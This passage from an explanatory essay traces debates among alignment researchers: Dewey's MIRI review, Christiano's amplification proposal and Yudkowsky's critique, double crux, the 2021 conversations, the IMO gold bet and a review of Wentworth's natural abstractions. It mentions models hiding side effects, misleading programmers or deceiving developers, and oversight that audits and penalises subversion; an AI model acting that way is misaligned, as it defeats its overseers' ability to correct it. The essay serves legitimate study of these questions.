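MIRI staff and Dewey's colleagues and advisers commented on the first version of the review. Many disagreed with his arguments or his probabilities, and some disagreed with one another. Dewey considered a heavy rewrite, but that could have taken a long time, and only a small circle would have been able to correct him in the meantime. He instead published the imperfect version with a warning that parts of it were very likely mistaken. MIRI had seen a draft but had not approved the text, and readers could not tell which of MIRI's objections Dewey had accepted.

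They learned more from the comments under the post, where Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, called the four-step argument "a decent summary" of why MIRI gave the research priority. But he would have changed the third step to say that many mistakes that seem small early in the design process can make the resulting system extremely hard to align. He compared these mistakes to an early-1970s decision about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security holes. He thought a serious flaw would more likely stop the system from working, or misalign it in a way its developers could easily see, than end in catastrophe.

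Soares's correction is useful because Dewey's wording made MIRI sound as if it expected almost any bug to be fatal. A critic could refute that claim, but not Soares's version, by pointing to software that works well enough despite its bugs.

Soares's other correction concerned Dewey's claim that the case for MIRI's research did not depend on particular ways an AI system might fail, only on the value of deep understanding in avoiding surprises. Soares said that MIRI often thought about kinds of failure that were easy to foresee, and gave logical uncertainty as an example of how it chose problems. Dewey was puzzled, since the example seemed to support what he already believed. A further reply on MIRI's behalf explained that foreseeable failures, such as a system misleading its programmers, shaped MIRI's whole programme, but that it expected each piece of theory to help with many of them. The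 last person to write in the thread promised a proper response but never posted one there.

Soares pointed to the usefulness of probability theory in machine learning as a reason to think such theory could apply to real systems. Even after years of conversations and a round of comments on the draft, he and Dewey were unsure whether they disagreed. Soares could not tell whether they had miscommunicated about what counts as a basic insight or disagreed about how much such insights help engineers.

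MIRI's comments on its own agenda could not fix another weakness in Dewey's review, which lay in its comparison of MIRI's research with an approach based largely on Christiano's writing. Dewey did not claim to represent Christiano's overall approach. Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on both agendas, suspected that Christiano's ideas looked better only because fewer people had attacked them. MIRI researchers had apparently found problems with these ideas but not written the problems down. Christiano answered that his proposal was easier to criticise because it was more concrete, and that many of its problems would eventually arise for MIRI too.

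Dai also found that all four technical advisers on the 2016 grant had a background in machine learning or favoured that approach to alignment. One was Christiano. Another commenter defended the choice, arguing that nobody outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, who had started out pursuing its approach. Dai replied with a list of other people who knew the work well. His complaint is reasonable even if every adviser was fair, because readers of a review that ranks two agendas need an accurate description of both.

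### The funding that followed

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) records a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years, made in October 2017, about three months after Dewey's post. That was $1.25 million a year, up from $500,000 for one year in 2016. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quotes the funder as saying that an outstanding machine learning researcher had reviewed MIRI's paper on logical induction, a method for handling logical uncertainty, very positively. The funder gave this review, rather than the exchange with Soares, as its reason for the increase. Before the review, it had found nobody with similar qualifications who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work.

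Open Philanthropy had kept its earlier grant small because it could not judge the technical quality of MIRI's research and was not convinced that the approach was valuable compared with others. The new opinion answered the first worry, but a good review of a theorem does little to show that the theorem will make AI safer, which is what Dewey and Soares had been arguing about. When Open Philanthropy (2019) added $2,652,500 over two years, it saw the basic advantages and disadvantages of supporting MIRI much as before.

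The wider argument also remained unsettled. By 2020 people outside MIRI were still reconstructing several possible cases for the research. One was that researchers who were less confused about reasoning could help developers foresee and fix safety problems, even without exact equations. Another was that a precise theory would make it possible to build an agent that its builders understood. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) called the research one of the most controversial approaches to AI safety and found that it was still unclear what the disagreements were.

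MIRI's plans at the time are still disputed. In August 2026 the AI researcher Richard Ngo published a history of the field, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*. Dai argued in the comments that a larger grant in 2016 would have paid for an attempt to build a self-improving AI with a small team. Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still intended this in 2016. Dai cited a plan from about 2013, the lack of any clear retraction, and something a former MIRI researcher had told him. Dewey's four steps, which Soares largely accepted, explain why the theory might matter but not what MIRI meant to do with it. An agreed sentence or two in 2017 about MIRI's intentions would have prevented this dispute.

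### How amplification works

Christiano's proposal begins with a person facing a question that would take her far more than an hour to answer. She breaks it into smaller questions and gives each one to a copy of an AI model that can do roughly what she could do in an hour. She combines their answers into an answer to the original question. Together, the person and the copies form an amplified system, which is more capable than she is but runs slowly and uses a lot of computation.

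Next, developers train a new model to answer as the amplified system would, but much faster and without the person. Christiano calls this distillation, which is unrelated to the shortened restatements of research also called distillations. The new model replaces the old copies, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the person uses ten copies of the model and training loses nothing. The starting model does one hour's worth of her thinking. The first amplified system does 11 hours' worth, one from her and ten from the copies. A model trained to imitate that system can also do 11, so the next amplified system does 1 + 10 × 11 = 111, and the one after that does 1,111.

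In practice, training would lose some of the amplified system's ability, and the proposal relies on this loss. Each new model should be stronger than the last but weaker than the amplified system that trains it, so that the amplified system can check its work. If this holds at every round, nobody has to trust a model that is smarter than its overseers.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018) lists as a common misconception that Christiano's whole agenda consists of running a model for longer and then imitating the result. Imitation mainly gets each new model started. Christiano expects most of the safety to come from oversight by the amplified system, which rewards the model for actions it approves of, asks the model to explain them, and occasionally audits one in great detail, severely penalizing anything subversive.

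### Yudkowsky's critique and Christiano's replies

Yudkowsky wrote *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* on 16 March 2018 and published it almost unedited, with Christiano's replies inserted in the text. MIRI also posted it on its blog. Yudkowsky said at the start that he could not claim to pass Christiano's ideological Turing test and that he might be attacking a straw man. His general complaint was that Christiano's answer to each objection seemed to make some other difficulty worse, so he could see no single version of the proposal that worked as a whole.

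Christiano's clearest correction was to Yudkowsky's belief that the proposal's central idea was to copy people exactly. Yudkowsky saw why this would be attractive. It is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as secretly using the computer's memory to send phone signals. An exact copy of a trustworthy person would have no such hidden behavior. But Yudkowsky argued that a model able to copy someone that precisely would already be dangerously powerful, and that a less precise copy would quickly lose this protection.

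Christiano agreed that exact imitation was implausible but said his approach did not depend on it. He planned to have a smarter overseer, with some access to the weaker model's internal workings, look for hidden side effects, and to search for situations in which the model would behave badly. Yudkowsky had misread him on an important point, so several paragraphs of sound argument did not apply to Christiano's proposal. Christiano's reply gave Yudkowsky something much better to argue against, because it said that he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed if Yudkowsky showed either of these methods to be impossible.

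Another part of Yudkowsky's description was out of date. He recalled a scheme in which developers would train a million models to predict what a person would do, compare their predictions, and discard the unfaithful ones by checking them against real people. He estimated that this would need about 14 million samples, each a day of somebody's thinking, and a million times as much computation. Christiano replied that he had mentioned the scheme as one possibility when Yudkowsky asked how anyone could solve the problem, and had since become pessimistic about it. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be fatal, and thought that even a tenfold one probably would be. He also thought Yudkowsky's sample estimate was far too high. This was a real mathematical disagreement, but it mattered little because Christiano had already lost faith in the scheme.

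In the argument about breaking up difficult thinking, by contrast, Yudkowsky understood the proposal well enough but still didn't believe it. He imagined agents who know only arithmetic in the morning, can learn algebra by evening, and then stop. He asked how any number of them, working in sequence, could invent an advanced method for training neural networks that requires calculus. They might do it by following rules none of them understood, like clerks carrying out the steps of a computer program, but then their good intentions would not control what the program did.

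Christiano denied that his case rested on good parts adding up to a good whole. Yudkowsky had not accused him of this, but had asked what narrower assumption he was using. Christiano answered that a system becomes misaligned when something inside it optimises for the wrong thing, so he wanted to start with agents that do no such optimising and combine them without introducing any. He thought that people would eventually reach good enough answers, even if each had little time. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far thinking can be divided into small pieces, and he proposed finding simple tasks on which their expectations differed and running experiments.

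Near the end, Yudkowsky listed what would make him take a practical interest in amplification. Among other things, imperfect copies of good people would have to stay good and together be capable enough to matter, using perhaps 20 times the normal computing power rather than a million times. Christiano called the difficulties legitimate and largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of them, "though not his account of my current beliefs". He did not give up any part of his proposal, and the doubts he admitted about the million predictors predated the critique. Yudkowsky continued to recommend giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

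The replies also show that a proponent can misdescribe a critic. Christiano wrote that MIRI's theoretical research could help mainly if its supporters planned to do without large-scale machine learning. A commenter objected that Soares expected an aligned system to combine machine learning with other methods, and that the more important disagreement was about how much anyone could do with the machine learning of 2018.

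Setting Christiano's replies into the text took Yudkowsky little time and protected readers from Yudkowsky's errors without hiding them. But readers have to follow a long argument against exact imitation before learning that Christiano doesn't rely on it. If Yudkowsky had first sent Christiano a one-page summary, he could have dropped that argument and spent the space on oversight. Part of the argument is the claim that imitating people well enough to preserve their good character would be very hard. A later commenter thought that progress in language models had made this claim look much worse than in 2018. Fluent imitation is some evidence against it, but doesn't answer Yudkowsky's question of whether a copy would stay good when developers assembled thousands of them into a strange bureaucracy.

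### How much work an accurate summary took

Alex Zhu published his FAQ on Christiano's agenda on 1 July 2018, less than four months after Yudkowsky wrote his critique. Zhu had been very confused about the agenda, discussed it with others who were also confused, and asked Christiano for clarification many times. His earlier drafts still contained serious errors, which Christiano asked him to correct.

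According to a note that Zhu added near the top after publication, Christiano had no major disagreements with the FAQ and considered it a reasonable representation of his views, though he might have expressed many small points differently. Yudkowsky had written in the comments that he did not want to spend much effort arguing with the FAQ until he knew how far Christiano agreed with it, so the endorsement gave him a reason to respond.

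The FAQ corrects several mistakes besides the one about imitation. Many people thought Christiano was claiming to have solved alignment, when he only felt optimistic that researchers could solve the remaining problems well enough. Zhu lists four that Christiano considered most important:

- guaranteeing how a system will behave in the worst case
- extracting useful information from what happens inside a model
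- defining corrigibility, roughly a system's caution about whether it is really helping and its willingness to check with the people it serves
- amplifying a model's abilities without making it misaligned

Zhu also admits that he was still confused about one part of the agenda, an idealised tree of assistants consulting copies of themselves. This admission makes the summary more useful, because critics know which part not to trust.

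The endorsed text narrowed the dispute over corrigibility to whether a model would learn it. Christiano believed corrigibility had a simple core that models could learn, and that a somewhat corrigible system would want to become more so. Yudkowsky replied that it was probably simpler than the whole of human values, but that training on human-labelled examples was unlikely to produce it, because deferring to others goes against the way capable minds tend to work. They still misunderstood each other elsewhere, and Christiano thought one of Yudkowsky's points was based on a misreading of his proposal.

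An onlooker said that the exchange progressed mostly by Christiano vetoing Yudkowsky's interpretations, and that this was bound to be slow because there are many more wrong interpretations than right ones. The onlooker asked why the two didn't sit down together for a weekend. Another reader preferred that they argue in public, so that other people could learn from it. Christiano and Yudkowsky argued at greater length in 2021 and later published those conversations.

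Readers also questioned the FAQ despite its endorsement. One thought it understated Christiano's ambition by saying that his assistants would "substantially" help people. This reader understood him to want aligned systems at least 90 per cent as efficient as unaligned competitors at any task. People were still publishing lists of resolved confusions about amplification in 2019 and new guides to it in 2020.

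Christiano, who had led OpenAI's language model alignment team, had moved to the Alignment Research Center by the time Filan (2021) interviewed him, but there is no sign that either Yudkowsky's critique or the FAQ prompted the move. One reader who had previously understood only pieces of the agenda wrote that the FAQ was the first thing that made the whole agenda clear to them, and was a major reason they eventually came to work on it.

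## Double crux and the 2021 conversations between Yudkowsky, Ngo and Christiano

Christiano named a crux in 2018 when he told Yudkowsky what would largely convince him that amplification was doomed. By then the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs reasoning workshops, had been teaching people for several years to look for cruxes together.

### How double crux works

Duncan Sabien, a CFAR instructor, wrote CFAR's first full public account of double crux in 2016. In his example, one person thinks middle school students should wear uniforms and another disagrees. The first believes uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes, and the second thinks this is wishful thinking. If this narrower claim is a crux for both, they have found a double crux.

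The procedure in CFAR's handbook had five steps at the time:

1. Find a disagreement. It can be a difference in confidence, as when one person thinks a claim 60 per cent likely and the other 90 per cent.
2. Make it concrete. Define the terms, choose a specific case, and where possible argue about what to do.
3. Look for cruxes. Each person lists their own before hearing the other's, and then they compare lists. They can also search aloud by saying what would make them stop believing something.
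4. Check the result. Each person imagines that the crux has turned out the other way and looks for any remaining reluctance to change their mind.
5. Repeat, treating the crux as the new disagreement, until they reach something they can look up or test.

Suppose Ines wants two engineers to spend March building a program that checks an AI model's code for bugs, and Tom wants them to do something else. Ines thinks human reviewers miss one serious bug in five, while Tom thinks they catch nearly all of them. The two could plant bugs in some code and count how many the reviewers find. Before they do, Tom imagines the test proving Ines right and realises he would still oppose the checker, because he expects it to overwhelm reviewers with false alarms. How many bugs reviewers miss is therefore a crux for Ines but not for Tom.

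They search again and find that the number of weekly false alarms is a double crux. Ines expects about five and would drop her plan if there were fifty. Tom expects fifty, but if there were five he would think the checker worth building even if it caught only a few extra bugs. They can estimate the number in an afternoon by running a rough prototype on last month's code.

Sabien counts finding a double crux as progress even before anyone settles it, because both people agree on what their disagreement depends on. He also warns that the method works differently when only one person knows it. An angry opponent who hears "let's talk about the underlying reasons for our beliefs" may suspect a trap.

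Double crux is easier for a critic than an ideological Turing test. The proponent states her own reasons, so the critic doesn't have to reconstruct them, and she can stop him when he starts refuting something she could give up without changing her mind. But she has to be present and willing to say where her view is vulnerable.

### Lewis's objection

Gregory Lewis, who had worked in public health, argued in 2017 that double cruxes are rare when reasonable people disagree about a difficult subject. His own opinions about MIRI's research, the existence of God and Britain's top rate of tax each rested on many considerations, some for and some against. If someone refuted the most important one, he might become less confident without changing sides. It would be even rarer for two opponents' views to depend on the same single claim.

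One person's crux may not be a crux for the other. Lewis had a bet with the researcher Carl Shulman about whether MIRI was doing good research. He expected to think considerably better of MIRI if he lost, but thought Shulman could lose and still think well of it for other reasons.

Lewis also proposed a test based on probability. If giving up the crux means giving up the belief, the belief can't be more likely than the crux. If someone opposes a tax rise only because it would cause a recession, and she thinks the recession is 60 per cent likely, she can be at most 60 per cent confident that the rise is a bad idea. If she is 90 per cent confident, she must have other reasons, so the recession isn't a crux. Lewis offered five-to-one odds that more than a quarter of the cruxes named by people trained in the method would break this rule.

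Lewis feared that searching for a double crux could also teach a bad habit. If experts' views seldom hang on a single claim, someone whose view does should suspect that she has given that claim too much weight. Two people who find the same crux may both have made this mistake. Lewis preferred what he had seen very good philosophers do. They name the considerations that most influence their views, start with the ones on which someone's confidence is most likely to change, and stop when they would learn more by reading.

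Sabien replied that most people's beliefs are less carefully balanced than this. In his experience, people collect many reasons after making up their minds, while the belief rests mainly on one. Another reader pointed out that the method still helps when no single consideration is decisive, since each person can pick the one that would change their view most. Lewis thought this conceded his point, because the phrase "strong consideration" already covered that.

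The best reply came from Eli Tyre, who had done the most to develop double crux at CFAR over the previous year. He agreed with much of the criticism but thought that a long list of reasons can hide a crux. For example, he had many reasons to believe that falling objects accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared, including textbooks, school experiments and a general trust in physics. If he learned that he was standing on the Moon, none of these reasons would matter any more, though none would be false. He also recalled an argument about open borders in which one person was astonished that the other expected hardly any more immigration than under existing American law. They settled that question with published statistics and a rough estimate.

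Arguments about AI contain many assumptions of this kind. A researcher may have ten reasons to expect gradual progress that all assume nobody is about to discover a much better algorithm. Lewis is probably right that the researcher won't list this assumption if someone asks for her crux. Tyre's example suggests that an opponent's surprise may reveal it.

### Evidence from workshops

CFAR's case for double crux relied mostly on the experience of its instructors and several hundred workshop participants. In one set of CFAR data, about half the participants found a double crux, and those who did tended to rate their conversations as more valuable. Lewis objected that people who have paid for a workshop and enjoyed the company are poor judges of whether it worked, as are the people who invented the method. Another problem with the ratings is that disagreements in which people find a double crux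 may be the easier ones, which would perhaps have gone well anyway.

Sabien described an informal comparison at one workshop, where two instructors taught double crux to half the group while he discussed with the other half how conversations go wrong and what good ones need. The half that learned double crux did noticeably better when they later tried to resolve disagreements. But they had also been taught to turn a disagreement into specific predictions. Sabien acknowledged that the other half had not, and this could explain the whole difference.

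Tyre ran half-day and full-day sessions to improve the method. He thought people left them much more skilled, based on his impression and his count of resolved conversations, but he gave no figures. Most of the complete successes he could remember were between CFAR staff. He had come to use a one-sided method more often, in which he tries to understand the other person's intuitions and that person needs no training. In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Sabien credits Tyre with a preparatory class on finding one's own cruxes and labels the material preliminary.

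None of these accounts gives outcome data for a facilitated session between alignment researchers. The closest guidance is a list by Dan, another member of CFAR, of disagreements in which he expected double crux to be especially useful. It includes whether to revive LessWrong or build a new site, and what a start-up's founders should work on. In each case, people who want roughly the same thing have to choose what to do next. Alignment researchers who share an office face choices like that, but researchers arguing about how AI will develop over twenty years usually don't. *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)* observed that the technique had not spread beyond circles close to CFAR and that people seemed to learn it mostly by word of mouth.

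### The conversations of 2021

In late 2021 MIRI published a series of written conversations in which Yudkowsky argued with other researchers about how AI would develop and how hard it would be to align. The participants kept searching for the claims behind their disagreements and for events they could bet on, though the conversations were not formal double-crux sessions.

Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, argued with Yudkowsky about alignment itself, with Nate Soares moderating. Ngo hoped that AI systems could do valuable intellectual work before they became dangerously good at pursuing goals. Yudkowsky thought that the most important tasks would require the ability to find plans that work, and that this ability was the source of the danger. Ngo wrote running summaries of both positions, and MIRI published them with the transcripts and other participants' replies. Yudkowsky's 2018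 critique of Christiano had included nothing similar. A summary written during an argument is easier to correct than one written afterwards, because the other person is still there and remembers what they meant.

In another part of the series, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI forecasting at Open Philanthropy, discussed the pace of AI progress, with comments from Bensinger, Ngo and Shulman. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, in which AI speeds up the economy over several years before any system becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity. Yudkowsky thought a hard takeoff was much more likely, with dangerous systems arriving before the economy has changed very much.

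Bensinger asked what role the observation that most innovations have a small impact played in the case for slow takeoff. He imagined one world in which researchers could reach an algorithm that does science as well as a person without enormous computing power, and another in which no such algorithm exists. Whether the algorithm exists is a fact about the physical world, and he did not see why the two worlds should otherwise have different histories of innovation. Someone who believes in slow takeoff can answer that this history shows that people rarely find a single idea that changes everything. Both positions are reasonable, but they disagree about which evidence counts, so people who hold them can watch the same technologies for years without either having to change their mind.

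### Why the search for predictions stalled

The comments under Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) show what happened when the two men looked for predictions. Yudkowsky had named several events that he thought more likely if Christiano was right:

- ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year
- the world economy doubling within some four-year period before the world ends
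- somebody spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model

Christiano accepted only the second as reasonable to bet on. He never expected many programmers to earn $10 million, and he thought a $10 trillion model would come only after people had faced the risk from misaligned AI. Yudkowsky had therefore misjudged what Christiano's view implied on two of the three points. They learned this because a bet requires both people to commit to a specific event, whereas a summary of Christiano's general outlook might never have mentioned programmers' pay.

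The bet on economic growth had a different problem. If Yudkowsky was right, the world would end before the economy doubled, and nobody could pay him. Christiano suggested paying out early, once events had ruled out four years of gradual growth. That might happen if the economy grew by 50 per cent in one year after growing by less than 10 per cent the year before. He admitted this was unsatisfying, since Yudkowsky would collect just before the world ended and could hardly win before 2045 otherwise.

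Yudkowsky and Christiano also looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could make bold predictions of his own, but they found no clear disagreement that would be settled soon enough. Their theories diverged most about the last few years before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The theories predicted much the same things about the years before that, or too little to bet on. Christiano suggested milder questions, such as whether anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run, because he thought events usually weaken a worldview a little and seldom refute it. His advice was sensible, but small shifts add up only over many bets, and the two had trouble agreeing on more than one.

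### The Olympiad bet

That one concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for the world's best high-school mathematicians. In November 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he would not be surprised if AI systems made shocking progress at proving theorems in 2023 and reached IMO gold-medal standard in 2024. A reader told him that forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a gold medal by 2025 a chance of about 8 per cent. Yudkowsky answered that his probability was at least 16 per cent. He later explained that he had simply doubled a forecast that struck him as absurd, and was making no claim about whether Christiano's number was lower.

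Christiano raised his estimates after looking up past problems and medal thresholds, and settled on 8 per cent for a gold medal and 4 per cent for solving the hardest problem. Under the terms he wrote out in February 2022, Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before any of the contests from 2022 to 2025 could earn gold on that contest's problems within the normal time limits. Yudkowsky had objected to the original challenge's rule that developers make the system open source before the contest, and the bet left it out.

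Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility instead of money. Yudkowsky gave a 16 per cent chance that an AI would win the gold medal, and Christiano gave 8 per cent. If an AI won, a reader who had trusted them equally as forecasters would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, a split of about 67 to 33. If no AI won, the split would be about 52 to 48 in Christiano's favour, because he had given that outcome a 92 per cent chance and Yudkowsky had given it 84 per cent. In information theory terms, Yudkowsky stood to gain one bit of credit and Christiano about an eighth of a bit. Christiano first recommended that readers shift their trust in this way, but he withdrew the advice when a commenter objected that neither man had spent much effort on the question.

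Both men thought a gold medal unlikely. A reader had told Yudkowsky that the bet would be more impressive if he chose something he considered more likely than not. He replied that he rarely had confident predictions about anything that was not already obvious. He may have been honestly describing how hard the future is to predict, but it also means that losing a single bet on these terms could not be strong evidence against his view.

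Christiano warned in advance that a gold medal was an unreliable measure. Contestants can sometimes win one by solving four or five problems, and an AI would get four attempts, one of which might happen to consist of problems that suit machines. A commenter who had served on the jury of another elite mathematics contest gave 2015 as an example. Two of the five easiest problems that year were in geometry, which computers can often solve with laborious algebra, and two more were of types that a specialised program might manage. Such a program could have scored 35 points out of 42 with no chance of solving the sixth problem.

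### July 2025

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that one of its language models had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's problems, exactly the threshold for gold. Both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that the IMO had certified Google's result, and that OpenAI had not entered and had evaluated its own model. Three former medallists marked OpenAI's proofs.

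*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reproduces a warning from the mathematician Terence Tao that students who would barely win bronze under normal conditions might reliably win gold if they had more time, worked as a team or submitted only their best attempts. Tao therefore distrusted comparisons between AI systems, or between AI systems and students, when developers chose their own testing conditions. His concern matters a great deal for judging how good the models were but less for the bet, because Christiano's terms mentioned time limits but not computing power or parallel attempts.

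The wording had already caused arguments. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, depended on Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledging the result. Some traders thought a new model should count if it won gold on the 2024 problems without having seen them. Christiano told them he would now count only the 2025 contest.

The deadline was also unclear, because both men had at some point written "end of 2025" when the formal terms referred to a system built before the contest. In another comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said a long delay before an announcement would make him more suspicious, since developers could have adjusted their system after seeing the problems. Google and OpenAI announced their results within days, so the ambiguity didn't matter.

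According to a commenter under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the market resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed the outcome, so Yudkowsky had won his bit. Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem did better. Under his rule, the hardest problem in 2025 was problem 6, which neither model solved. Yudkowsky lost nothing on that forecast because he had never given a probability for it.

Christiano had explained in 2022 how a gold medal would change his mind. He expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. Each change roughly doubles the odds. He added that he would change his estimates somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. Neither man seems to have published an account of how much the medals actually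 changed his other forecasts. Even so, Christiano's advance statement makes the result more useful than the win alone, because readers can see which of his beliefs should have changed and in which direction.

It is less clear how surprising the medals should have been. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that they revealed little about progress in AI. By bad luck, the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was far harder than any they had solved. Christiano had foreseen this possibility when he called gold a noisy measure. But many forecasters had expected too little progress in mathematics. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, recalled that in 2021 he had predicted a score of 30 per cent on a much easier set of problems by July 2025, and had thought everyone else was too optimistic.

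### What a mathematics bet can settle

Before the bet was resolved, Christiano listed the questions it would not answer. He had never worked on theorem proving, so he was mostly testing an intuition about an unfamiliar field. He and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for theorem proving. The field had attracted little investment and had little economic importance, so it was a poor test of his belief that progress is smooth in crowded, valuable industries. There was also hardly any past trend to extrapolate.

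One commenter took Yudkowsky's side but expected to have different reasons, and thought that most people working in deep learning would put the chance above 16 per cent. Christiano said this made him uneasy and he would have preferred a bet in which Yudkowsky held the more unusual opinion. If many people who reject Yudkowsky's ideas about intelligence would have won the same bet, his win is weak evidence for those ideas. Another commenter admitted to having lost track of which underlying views had produced the disagreement.

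The bet is even less relevant to the argument between Yudkowsky and Ngo, because marking a model's proofs as correct doesn't show whether the model is trying to deceive its developers.

Still, the result has some indirect bearing on alignment. Christiano thought a gold medal would suggest that the speed of AI progress depends more on what people choose to work on and how much engineering they put in than on a steady increase in scale. Progress could then jump when somebody tries something new, leaving less time to find and correct mistakes. For example, a reader might give alignment a 60 per cent chance of failing in a hard takeoff and a 20 per cent chance otherwise (both figures are invented). If she raises her probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, as Christiano planned to, her overall probability of failure rises from 32 to 40 per cent. This noticeable change comes entirely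 from what she already believed about takeoff and alignment. A reader who thinks alignment is equally hard at any speed should not change her estimate.

It is also debatable whether the events of 2025 looked like a jump, and the answer depends on whether one looks at the scores or the methods. Google's systems had scored 28 points in 2024 with more time, so the scores alone show a fairly gradual rise, as Christiano might have expected. But the 2024 systems were specialised, whereas the new models used more general methods. OpenAI said that a small team had succeeded with an idea few people believed in, which is closer to how Yudkowsky expects important advances to happen, though OpenAI had an interest in telling the story that way.

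The bet took more than three and a half years to settle one question and transfer one bit of credit. Christiano had wanted a larger portfolio of bets, and the Forecasting Research Institute later had forecasters quantify many possible cruxes at once. Yudkowsky and Christiano might have found a better second bet in the experiments on dividing up thinking that Christiano proposed in 2018. Researchers could have run such an experiment in months, and a clear failure would have weakened Christiano's actual proposal.

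## Reviews of natural abstractions and shard theory, 2022 to 2023

In 2022 and 2023, alignment researchers reviewed two newer agendas. John Wentworth's natural abstractions agenda tries to explain why very different minds might use the same concepts. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner started, tries to explain how training gives an AI its values. Both agendas were developed over many posts, so the reviewers had to work out a summary before they could criticise much. Some checked their summaries carefully with the proponent, while others ran out of time or patience.

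### Wentworth's agenda in plain terms

An abstraction, in Wentworth's sense, is a summary that leaves out an enormous amount of information about a system but still predicts what the system will do nearly as well as a fuller description. For example, an engineer can ignore almost everything about the moving electrons in a computer and track only the voltages at various points on the chip. A programmer can ignore the voltages too and think of the chip as a logical circuit.

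He thinks that most minds, human or artificial, learn roughly the same abstractions, because only some information travels far enough to be useful. A mouse running from a cat gains nothing by tracking each of the cat's hairs, since noise drowns out their effects before they reach the mouse. The cat's position and direction affect the mouse, and they would affect almost anything else nearby, whatever its goals.

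In Wentworth's mathematical version of this idea, natural abstractions depend on redundant information, which can be recovered from many different parts of a system. For example, one can estimate how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of its metal, but can learn how an atom is jittering only from that atom. One finds the redundant information by picking a part of the system at random, erasing its value, drawing a new value that fits all the other parts, and repeating this many times. The gear's speed survives because it can still be estimated from the untouched patches, while an atom's jitter is lost once its own value has been redrawn.

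An earlier result, the telephone theorem, concerns information passed along a chain, as in the children's game. Each step can lose information about the starting point but can't add any. Since the amount can't fall below zero, the losses must shrink towards zero, and whatever information is left far down the chain passes from one link to the next almost perfectly. Wentworth wanted to use results like this to build a tool that would find the abstractions inside a trained AI model and compare them with human ones.

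If AI models share human concepts, alignment becomes easier. Developers could look inside a model for its concept of honesty, say, and try to direct the model towards it. If a model's concepts are alien, developers would first have to get it to use ours.

### A review checked with its subject

In March 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long review of Wentworth's agenda. They had met with him to check their understanding and had sent him a draft. They kept their own opinions almost entirely to a final section and described his views in the rest, but warned that they might still have misunderstood some of them.

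The reviewers broke the agenda into nine claims. One is the background assumption that our universe allows good summaries at all, four concern which minds learn which abstractions, and four concern the mathematics. Separating the claims lets a critic accept one and reject another. For example, all minds might draw their abstractions from the same limited set, yet an AI might use some that people cannot learn. This possibility matters a great deal for safety, and a reader who knew only the general hypothesis could easily miss it.

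They also completed two of the agenda's proofs. Wentworth had published reasonably detailed sketches of both about a year and a half earlier, but nobody had finished them. Chan wrote out a full proof of the telephone theorem, and Lang did the same for a generalised version of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, which says that if a short summary captures everything relevant in a large body of data, then most of the data must follow a simple kind of probability distribution.

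The reviewers learned things from talking to Wentworth that they could not have learned from his posts. In 2022 he had mentioned a proof that would connect the second theorem to redundant information. He told the reviewers that the proof was wrong and that he thought the statement itself was 80 per cent likely to be false. He was also less confident in his exact definitions of redundancy than in most of his other claims. A critic who relied on the posts might have spent weeks attacking a result that Wentworth had already given up, much as Yudkowsky did with Christiano's million predictors.

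### What Wentworth conceded

Wentworth answered the review point by point in the comments. He agreed completely with the criticism that his results leave out how a mind represents its abstractions. The reviewers illustrated this with a scrambling function that is easy to apply but practically impossible to reverse. By the measures Wentworth used, a scrambled message contains as much information as the original, though nobody can read it. Two minds could therefore share an abstraction according to his theory even if neither could understand the other's version. Wentworth said this problem had been his main work for the past month.

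Wentworth also agreed that his theorems describe infinite limits, whereas people use abstractions at ordinary distances. Someone standing a few feet from a gear can see how fast it is turning, but noise would wipe out that information before it reached another galaxy. A theorem about what information survives at unlimited distance therefore excludes the gear's speed, which was supposed to illustrate the theory. He had been working on this problem for a couple of months.

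Wentworth's third concession was that he had been overexcited and claimed too much when he wrote that it was "basically proven" that a few numbers are enough to summarise what matters about distant parts of the universe. The reviewers also believed that a few numbers are enough, but pointed out that the theorems don't show it. The telephone theorem shows that the surviving information passes on reliably, but not how much of it there is. Wentworth had assumed from his experience of physics that reliable information would also be compact, and he now thought this was arguably false in general.

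Despite the meetings and the draft, another misunderstanding emerged only in the comments. Wentworth explained that he had kept his proofs informal because the right theory would have to cover finite systems and he didn't yet know what it would look like. The reviewer who replied had not realised this from his posts, which suggested that much of the theoretical work was finished. The reviewer expected most of the work to be in turning the ideas into statements about finite systems. Wentworth answered that the reviewer's instincts might be better than his own, since the finite case had turned out harder than he expected.

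Critics seldom get concessions this specific. None of them amounts to giving up the hypothesis that minds share abstractions, but together they mean that the theorems support it much less than a casual reader of Wentworth's posts would have thought.

### What he disputed

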